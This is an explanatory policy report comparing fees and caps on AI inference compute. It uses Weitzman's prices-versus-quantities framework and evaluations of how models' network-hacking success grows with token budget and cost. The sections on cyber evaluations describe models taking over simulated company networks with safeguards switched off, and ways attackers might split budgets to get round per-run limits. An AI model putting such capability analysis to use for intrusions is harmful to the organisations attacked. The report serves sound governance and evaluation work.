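# Fees or caps for AI inference compute: prices versus quantities when capability depends on how much a model is run

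## What does it mean to govern inference by price or by quantity?

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a coding agent a task. Models can often do more when they are given more of it, both on useful tasks and on dangerous ones such as cyberattacks. A government or company that wants to limit the danger can therefore govern how much models are run, as well as the models themselves. It can raise the price of inference with a tax or other fee, or it can limit the amount people use with caps, quotas and licences. Economists call this the choice between prices and quantities. Martin Weitzman published the standard analysis in 1974, and most applications since then have concerned pollution.

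### Training, inference and the budget of a run

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds text through the model in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Inference uses the trained parameters to produce new tokens. Providers bill by the token, but regulators have mostly measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

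The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that training compute for many language models is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Running a model doesn't adjust its parameters, so it takes only about 2 × P operations per token, or just under 8 billion for this model. The model would have to write about 10 trillion tokens before running it had taken as much computation as training it. A single answer therefore uses a negligible amount of compute compared with training, but a service with millions of users can use more than training did.

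The inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of money, that someone allows for one attempt at one task. Total inference is all the inference that a market or country uses over a period. Suppose ten million people each get an answer of 1,000 tokens, and one person uses 10 billion tokens on a single attempt to break into a company's network. Each case adds 10 billion tokens to the total, so a limit on total inference treats them alike, even though the budgets differ by a factor of ten million.

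Most of the recent interest concerns the budget. Developers have found several ways to get better results from a bigger budget. According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, the main ones are longer chains of reasoning before the answer and repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts. Ansari also identifies agents, models that work in a loop with software tools and a memory, as a separate source of capability at the point of use. The stock of chips links the budget to the total. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a task takes 100 times more inference than before, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once.

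### Why existing rules measure training

The AI laws now in force that use a compute threshold all apply it to training. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above it counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above that threshold to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A federal reporting rule under President Biden also used 10^26, until the next administration revoked it.

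*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives four good reasons for basing the threshold on training compute. Training compute has tracked capability fairly well. A developer can estimate it before the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the burden falls on firms that can afford it (one estimate the study cites puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million). The study recommends using the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, and using other tools to measure how dangerous they actually are.

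None of this covers what a customer does with the model afterwards. Ansari compared the EU, American and British threshold regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Erben and colleagues treat the omission as deliberate, because downstream users do the extra inference and the threshold is meant to bind developers. The EU's code of practice does require developers of the most advanced models to account for inference when they assess risk. But none of these regimes puts a price on inference or limits its amount.

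Ord objects that extra inference can substitute for missing training. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Run with 10,000 times more inference, it might perform at the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. It would still count as a small model under the threshold because the model itself has not changed. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that ten times more inference on a task is worth about three to ten times more training. A user with one important target can apply the 10,000-fold increase to that target alone, without increasing inference on other tasks.

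Ord has softened his view of how much this weakens the thresholds. In the abstract of the first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that rapid scaling of inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training compute. In the October 2025 version, he changed this to "potentially undermine". He also concedes there that the gains often reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, and that the most capable models will probably still be ones that have had a great deal of training.

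Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the example against public benchmark results. To score 70% on a set of hard science questions, models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference can replace one order of magnitude of training, although these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2. At these rates, making up three orders of magnitude in training would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times more inference, so Ord's 10,000 is a reasonable estimate. It is less clear whether extra inference can make up so large a gap at all. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as token counts rose, and models with more training did better at any given token count. Ruiloba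 Portilla concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for the jump in capability that inference can give. The data cover only single benchmark runs and leave out repeated sampling with a filter to pick the successes. This gap matters for misuse because repeated sampling is the obvious method for an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

To patch the thresholds, Ord suggests either adding a second, lower one, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large inference budgets, or shifting towards testing what models can do with a lot of inference. EU law leaves room for the second approach, because the Commission may classify a model by its capabilities whatever its training compute. The Commission may also amend the threshold, but it has been slow to do so. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming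 test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the old number. These changes would improve how models are sorted by risk, whereas fees and caps on inference would affect how much anyone runs a model after its release.

### Inference inside the laboratory

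Developers run models to serve customers, which Ord calls inference-at-deployment. They can also run a model at great length to produce worked solutions and train the next model on the good ones, which he calls inference-during-training. The law already treats the two uses differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, computation used to generate private training data counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even if the developer discards the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation for data that the developer makes public does not count. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) but does not mention generating data.

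The difference matters to an authority that wants to charge for inference, because inference in the laboratory can turn into capability that later takes almost no compute to use. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind started with an untrained network and had it play 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that called the network thousands of times per move. The search made the network a much stronger player but used much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had found, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the network with search had a rating of 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search it still reached 3,055, so one call per move now achieved much of what had once taken thousands.

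When Ord wrote, it was uncertain whether the same loop works for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds the preconditions in place, most importantly that the cost of reaching a given score on a composite benchmark has fallen about 73-fold per year, though public data cannot show whether laboratories are running the loop. If they are, a fee on the tokens that customers buy would miss the expensive stage, which is the laboratory's own inference, and fall on the cheap one. To reach the expensive stage, a government would have to charge or limit the developer directly for computation that is never sold or invoiced.

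### The instruments

The economic case for intervening starts from external harm, meaning damage to people who are neither the user nor the provider. For example, when an attacker uses purchased tokens to hold a hospital's records for ransom, the attacker weighs the cost of the tokens against the ransom and the provider weighs its costs against its revenue, but neither counts the hospital's loss.

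The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed the classic remedy, a charge equal to the harm that one more unit causes, so that buyers take that harm into account. Suppose that each additional million tokens carries a one in ten million chance of contributing to an attack that costs others $5 million. The expected harm is 50 cents, so the corrective, or Pigouvian, fee is 50 cents per million tokens. A user who would gain less than that from the tokens, after paying the provider, will not buy them. The provider's ordinary price is separate from this fee, since it covers chips and power and would be the same if the service were harmless.

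The other instruments work on quantity, and the table sets them beside the fee.

| Instrument | What it does | An example with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective fee | Adds a charge per unit equal to the marginal harm | Providers pay the treasury 50 cents for every million tokens they sell |
| Cap | Limits total inference | All the data centres in a country together may produce only so many tokens a month |
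| Quota | Limits one user, firm or run | No account may spend more than 100 million tokens on one task |
| Licensed quota | Gives a quota only to approved holders, for approved purposes | A security firm gets 10 billion tokens a month to test its clients' networks |
| Tradable permit | Gives a right to one unit under a cap, which the holder may sell | A translation company sells the permits it does not need to a drug developer |
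| Structured access | Keeps the model on the provider's servers and allows different users different capabilities | Anyone may ask about a software flaw, but only verified defenders may have the model write code that exploits it |

A cap on total inference does not set how much any one run may use, nor does a quota per run limit the total. Structured access can work without counting tokens, but it depends on the provider keeping control of the model. It therefore cannot restrict the use of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that as extra inference narrows the gap between open models and the best closed ones, malicious users may turn to the open ones.

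The comparison with pollution is imperfect in every row of the table, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the harm from a million tokens depends on what they are used for. A uniform fee charges the same 50 cents whether those tokens go into a school essay or into ransomware.

### When a fee and a cap give the same result

To set that difficulty aside, suppose all inference in a market is alike. Let q be total inference in trillions of tokens a day. Suppose the marginal private value, which is what another million tokens is worth to users minus the cost of supplying them, is 10 − q dollars. It falls as q rises because the most valuable uses come first. Suppose the marginal harm is 1 + q/2 dollars per million tokens. With no policy, use grows until another million tokens is worth only what it costs to supply, at q = 10. The best level is q = 6, where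 marginal value and marginal harm are both $4 per million tokens.

A regulator who knows both lines can reach 6 trillion tokens a day with either a fee or a cap. With a fee of $4 per million tokens, users stop at 6 trillion because the next million is worth less to them than the fee. With a cap of 6 trillion and tradable permits, the users who value inference most buy the permits, and competition among them drives the permit price to $4. The same users get the tokens and the harm is the same, but the money may go to different people. A fee or a permit auction raises $24 million a day for the treasury, while free permits leave that sum with whoever receives them. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) note that economists have shown this equivalence repeatedly, for pollution and for fisheries. It also holds when some uses, such as writing ransomware, do more harm than others, such as writing essays,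 provided the regulator knows the harm of each use and can set a separate fee or quota for each.

No regulator knows that much. Suppose inference turns out to be worth $3 more per million tokens than the regulator expected when setting the policy. Use rises to 9 trillion tokens a day under the $4 fee, but stays at 6 trillion under the cap, where the permit price rises to $7. The best level would now be 8 trillion, so the fee allows too much and the cap too little. Which error is worse depends on how steeply value and harm change with quantity, which is the subject of Weitzman's formula. The two instruments also differ when enforcement is weak, even if the regulator has both lines right. A user who moves to an open-weight model on private hardware escapes the fee. Under a cap, the same move frees a permit for someone else, so total inference exceeds the limit.

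## How does dangerous capability grow with the inference budget?

The best measurements come from computer security, where researchers have run the same models on the same tasks with different budgets, up to 100 million tokens. A common starting point is *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the security firm Irregular.

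### Success rises with the logarithm of the budget

The institute and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private hacking exercises. Most of these exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. Both used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the model can keep working once the record is too long for it to read at once.

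Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the institute's success rate. The relationship is s = a + b × log₁₀(B), where s is the success rate, B is the budget in tokens, and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had often stopped improving at smaller budgets because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models benefited from 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

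These budgets are cheap. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on easy challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few. The AI Security Institute cautions that its samples are large enough to show the trend but too small to determine exact success rates. It also says it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the surrounding software's.

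Irregular also proposes a measure more relevant to whoever pays for the attempts: cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard challenges, it first falls as the budget rises, because very short attempts almost never work. It later rises again, because in many long attempts the model made a fatal mistake early and kept running. An attacker with limited money would therefore stop well before extra tokens no longer helped at all.

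The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* offers task length as an explanation for why success follows a logarithm. The institute compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run of a task with the time a skilled person would need. It did this for 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tracks how long a task AI can complete. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

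Suppose a test contains twenty tasks that need between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, twenty that need between 1 and 10 million, and twenty that need between 10 and 100 million. Each tenfold increase in the budget makes twenty more tasks solvable, so the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. If most of the tasks were about equally long, the success rate would rise steeply over a narrow range of budgets. The linear trend therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks in the test, and it describes an average over many targets. The odds of breaking into one particular target can change much more abruptly as the budget grows.

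The same data look more dramatic when the institute measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upper figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took an expert about 12 hours when the AI Security Institute described it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimated that the horizon at a fixed 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A rise from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress in the models at that rate, so a limit that cut budgets by 95% would set attackers back by about that long. The delay would be shorter if progress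 has sped up, and the two newest models in that analysis beat the trend by a wide margin.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

Hacking ability may be unusually responsive to the inference budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, though only two models took all seven. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they only acknowledged receiving it. Data for the two hacking benchmarks came from the institute's earlier tests, which used a nearly identical set-up.

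The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the much larger one in the study. To make the benchmarks comparable, the last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
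| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs and additions to real software | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its slope between half the maximum budget and the maximum is less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table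 because it rests on only twelve problems and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public benchmark results shows stronger diminishing returns. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. The contrast is partly due to method, because Ruiloba Portilla compares runs by different models, and a model may use many tokens because it is doing badly on the task. McFadyen and colleagues follow each run as it proceeds and count its best answer so far, so the measured score cannot fall as the run continues. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. Best-answer scoring suits an attacker who can test each attempt and discard the failures, but it overstates the performance of a model giving medical advice to someone who cannot tell which answer is best.

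Extra inference also helps strong models more than weak ones on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which had taken nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, though the smaller model gained at least as much on some easier benchmarks. This makes it less likely that someone could bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one on a difficult attack just by running it longer.

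The AI Security Institute suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The feedback experiment partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the model can check its work by running code, this feedback made no statistically significant difference.

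None of these studies measured help with biological weapons, persuasion or AI research. If the institute's explanation is right, performance on AI research should improve with bigger budgets when the experiments are quick and consist of code. Performance should improve less in laboratory biology, where results take days, and in persuasion, where a model rarely gets feedback on whether it has changed anyone's mind. These are guesses based on results in other fields. HealthBench's flat curve doesn't settle the question for biology, because clinical advice is a different skill, and McFadyen and colleagues say the curve may come from their set-up or automated grader.

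### Attacks on whole networks

A real intrusion combines many such exercises, so the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete takeover has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

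No model the institute had tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The evidence on gains above that budget is mixed. The institute expected recent models to keep improving past 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high number of steps and the oldest model at a low number.

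*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a much harder network than The Last Ones, which was weakly defended and had a deliberate way in. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, and the institute spent five months designing and building it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

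Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the model a head start. To get the same result against a guarded company, a customer of the public service would have to get past both the safeguards and a security team. The $168 is therefore better read as the price of the computation alone.

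These cost figures also come from successful runs rather than from tests at a series of budgets, so they don't show how capability grows with budget. They show how quickly a spending limit can go out of date. A limit of $200 per run would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### How a chain of steps can produce a jump

Even if extra tokens improve each part of an attack only gradually, the chance of completing the whole attack can rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the attack is then p³², which is about 3% when p is 90%, 7% at 92%, 14% at 94%, 27% at 96% and 52% at 98%. Over this range, each two-point increase in p roughly doubles the chance of completing the attack.

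A bigger budget can raise p by allowing retries. If a model detects that a step has failed and has the budget for one more try with the same 90% chance, its success rate on each step rises to 99%. The chance of completing all 32 steps then rises from 3% to about 72%, although a completed attack uses only about a tenth more tokens than one in which every step works the first time.

The results on The Last Ones fit this picture only loosely. If all steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. With only ten runs, the difference could be chance. It could also arise because real steps differ in difficulty and a model that gets stuck at one can search for another route.

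### How large a cut would matter

When success rises with the logarithm of the inference budget, small restrictions on that budget barely reduce success on the average task. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Drawing a straight line between those points on a logarithmic scale adds about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens and gives the following success rates.

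| Budget per attempt | Cut from 50 million tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | None | 30% |
| 25 million | 50% | 25% |
| 5 million | 90% | 12% |
| 2 million | 96% | 5% |

Halving the budget removes only 5 of the 30 points. A regulator would have to cut 96% of the tokens to bring the rate down to 5%.

The result is different for one long target, The Last Ones. The same cut from 50 million to 25 million tokens would have prevented every model the institute had then tested from completing it, since none did so with fewer than 30 million. A modest limit can therefore stop a particular attack if it is set just below the budget the attack needs. But a regulator would have to know that budget, which differs between targets and falls as models improve.

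Attackers can also respond to a limit on each attempt by making more attempts. In the table's example, ten attempts with 5 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt with 50 million. If every attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. If instead the model always beats the same 12% of targets and only those, ten attempts are no better than one.

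McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade on their five non-hacking benchmarks by splitting a fixed token total among ten runs and counting a success if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, it rose by only 3 to 6 points, and the single long run did better at smaller totals. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs even at the largest total. Long tasks seem to need long runs. If hacking is like software work in this respect, a limit per run would be harder to get around than the simple calculation suggests.

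A dollar limit would also weaken as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 73-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in spending would lose its effect in a little over six months.

### Do defenders gain as much from extra tokens?

Defenders run models too, so a general limit would also reduce their capability somewhat. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack and defence using the same agent software. It tested attack on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and defence on 31 questions from a public exercise in which an analyst searches a fictional company's records to work out how two intrusions happened. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per task. The researchers then rescored the completed runs, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

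| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit → full budget | Defence score, $0.80 limit → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with spending, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. The evidence for a general difference is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Opus 4.8 had little left to gain in defence, and GPT-5.5 had little left to gain in attack. The extra money removed 42% of Opus 4.8's remaining failures in attack and 30% in defence, compared with about 30% and 27% for GPT-5.5. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, shows a large gap that limited room to improve cannot explain. When the researchers doubled its defence budget to $4.20 in a separate test, its score rose by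 just 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

The defence exercise is also old and public. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored at least half of the points from the questions alone, without the records, so some of the answers were probably in their training data. Recalling an answer takes very few tokens, which would make the defence curve look flatter than it would be for a new intrusion.

Besides investigating past intrusions, defenders search their own software for flaws before anyone else finds them. This takes much the same skill as attacking, so the capture-the-flag curves should apply to both. But an attacker may need only one flaw, whereas a defender has to find and repair as many as possible. None of these experiments measured whether extra tokens speed up the repairs.

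For some models, the provider's safeguards affected the attack score much more than the budget did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused most of the Cybench challenges and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2% under the same spending limit. The largest gain in the table from a bigger budget is 19 points. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other changes at OpenAI between the two sets of runs may explain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain.

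## When does a fee beat a cap in theory?

Even with all of these measurements, a regulator would have to set a fee or a cap before knowing how much people will want to run models or how much harm that will do. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman worked out which instrument leads to a smaller loss when the regulator guesses wrong.

He started from the view that neither instrument has a general advantage, because finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. He pointed out that private companies could allocate their own resources through internal prices but almost never do. Ford and General Motors ran small trials and went back to ordinary planning.

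### From clean air to tokens

In the original model, a regulator wants more of something good, such as clean air, that is costly to produce. For inference, the counterpart of clean air is a token that nobody generates. Users lose the value of the tokens they forgo, and everyone else avoids the harm those tokens would have caused. The algebra is the same if q counts tokens generated instead of tokens forgone, which is easier to picture.

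Let q again be total inference in trillions of tokens a day, with prices in dollars per million tokens. The two lines are:

marginal private value = v + θ − bq

marginal harm = h + dq

The constants v and h only set the height of the lines. The slopes are b and d. When total use rises by a trillion tokens a day, the value of the next million tokens falls by b dollars and marginal harm rises by d dollars. The regulator's error in forecasting demand is θ, which averages zero and has variance σ² (the average of its square). Users know θ when they decide how much to buy, but the regulator has to set the fee or the cap before learning it.

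### Deriving the price advantage

The best cap, q̂, is the quantity at which expected marginal value equals marginal harm. Setting v − bq̂ equal to h + dq̂ gives q̂ = (v − h)/(b + d).

The best fee is the height at which those two lines cross, p̂ = v − bq̂. Users buy until another million tokens is worth only p̂ to them, so v + θ − bq = p̂, which gives q = q̂ + θ/b. Average use is the same under the fee as under the cap, but under the fee, use in any one period differs from q̂ by θ/b.

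Call that difference x. When demand is higher than expected, x is the extra inference that the fee allows and the cap prevents. The first extra token is worth θ more than the harm it does. With each further trillion tokens a day the gap narrows by b + d, because value falls by b and harm rises by d. The net gain from all the extra use is therefore

θx − (b + d)x²/2.

Putting in x = θ/b turns this into θ²/b − (b + d)θ²/(2b²), which simplifies to θ²(b − d)/(2b²). The same expression holds when demand is lower than expected and x is negative. Since the average of θ² is σ², the expected advantage of the fee is

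Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

The fee does better than the cap if b is larger than d, worse if b is smaller, and equally well if the two slopes are equal. The size of the forecasting error affects how much better one is than the other, but not which one is better. If the typical error doubles, Δ becomes four times as large and keeps the same sign.

The reason is that a fee fixes the price and lets quantity move, while a cap does the reverse, as Weitzman (2018) restates in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. Under a fee, quantity adjusts to the surprise so that marginal value stays at p̂. Under a cap with tradable permits, quantity stays at q̂ and the permit price moves to p̂ + θ. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, describes the choice as one about flexibility. Freedom to adjust quantity saves users more when their value line is steep, but it harms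 everyone else more when the harm line is steep.

### Two harm curves

Suppose demand is equally likely to be high, with marginal private value at 14 − q, or low, with it at 10 − q. The average line is 12 − q, so b is 1, θ is plus or minus 2, and σ² is 4. Take two possible harm lines, 2 + 0.25q and 2(q − 6). Both cross the average line at 8 trillion tokens a day and $4, which are therefore the best cap and the best fee in either case.

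| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Use with a $4 fee | 10 | 6 |
| Use with a cap of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Best use if marginal harm is 2 + 0.25q | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Best use if marginal harm is 2(q − 6) | 8.67 | 7.33 |

With the shallow harm line, 2 + 0.25q, the fee misses the best level by 0.4 trillion tokens and the cap by 1.6 trillion. A miss of m trillion tokens costs (b + d)m²/2, in millions of dollars a day, because a trillion tokens at $1 per million comes to $1 million. The loss is therefore $0.1 million a day under the fee and $1.6 million under the cap, so Δ is +1.5. The formula gives the same figure, 4 × (1 − 0.25)/2.

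With the steep line, 2(q − 6), harm begins at 6 trillion tokens, and each further trillion raises marginal harm by $2. The best level of usage therefore changes little with demand. Under the fee, usage is 1.33 trillion tokens away from that level, for a loss of $2.67 million a day. Under the cap, it is 0.67 trillion away and the loss is $0.67 million a day, so Δ is −2.

Carbon dioxide is the best-known application. The damage depends on the stock that has built up in the atmosphere, and what the world emits over five or ten years is a small fraction of that stock. The harm line is therefore nearly flat over such a period, and most economists who have followed this reasoning favour a carbon tax over permits. The relevant slope is the one over the period for which the policy stays fixed, even if the total harm is eventually terrible.

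### Why uncertainty about harm alone drops out

The formula has no term for uncertainty about harm, although the regulator is usually at least as unsure about harm as about demand. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, show why with two diagrams. Polluters respond to their own costs and to the tax, not to the damage they do to others. If the regulator knows their costs, a tax and a quantity limit lead to the same pollution even if the damage estimate is badly wrong.

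The same is true of tokens. Suppose demand is exactly as forecast, at 12 − q, but the shallow harm line turns out $1 higher than expected. The best level would have been 7.2 trillion tokens a day, but use is 8 trillion under either the fee or the cap, so society loses $0.4 million a day in both cases. If demand is also uncertain and the two errors are unrelated, the extra use under a fee is more harmful than expected as often as it is less harmful, so the effect averages out.

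A regulator who doesn't know whether another million tokens does 40 cents or $40 of harm will still set either a fee or a cap badly. But that is no reason to prefer one over the other, unless the regulator is also uncertain about the slope d or about how harm and demand move together.

The result also depends on users ignoring harm when they decide. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the release of a new AI system, where the developer's expectations about risk do affect the decision. They find that corrective taxes fall short in this model because developers' beliefs about the danger differ and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow or withdraw the system.

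### When value and harm move together

The two errors may well be related. A new model that writes better code makes each token worth more to programmers, and it may also make each token more useful to someone breaking into a network. Under a fee, use would then jump just as tokens became more dangerous.

Let η be the error in the regulator's estimate of marginal harm. The extra use under the fee, θ/b, now does ηθ/b more harm than expected. The average of ηθ is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to have the same sign. The full formula is

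Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov/b.

Weitzman gave the equivalent in a footnote. Take the shallow harm line, but let it rise by $1 when demand is high and fall by $1 when demand is low. The covariance is 2 × 1 = 2, and Δ falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The best levels of use are now 8.8 and 7.2, so the cap at 8 misses by 0.8 each time, while the fee, which still gives 10 and 6, misses by 1.2. A shift in harm of just 75 cents in the same direction as demand would eliminate the fee's advantage. If harm instead fell by $1 when demand was high, perhaps because the same new model helped defenders more than attackers, Δ would rise to +3.5.

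When harm always moves by a fixed fraction k of the movement in value, the fee wins if d/b + 2k < 1. If marginal harm moves by more than half as much as private value, the cap wins even when the harm line is flat. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, reach a related conclusion about carbon from a different mechanism. Because new technology and the pollution already in the air both last, one innovation shifts both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from them. They find that the ratio of these shifts matters as much as the ratio of the slopes, so they dispute the usual case for a carbon tax.

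Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, complained that environmental economists had treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant for two decades. He found that, with plausible numbers, correlation between uncertain benefits and costs can turn a recommendation for prices into one for quantities, while the reverse seems less likely. A regulator should therefore try to learn the sign of the correlation before relying on the slopes of the marginal benefit and cost curves.

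### Emergencies and flat curves

The case for setting a quantity is strongest where harm changes abruptly. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. He also imagines a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but it is still better than offering a price per flight without knowing how many planes will come.

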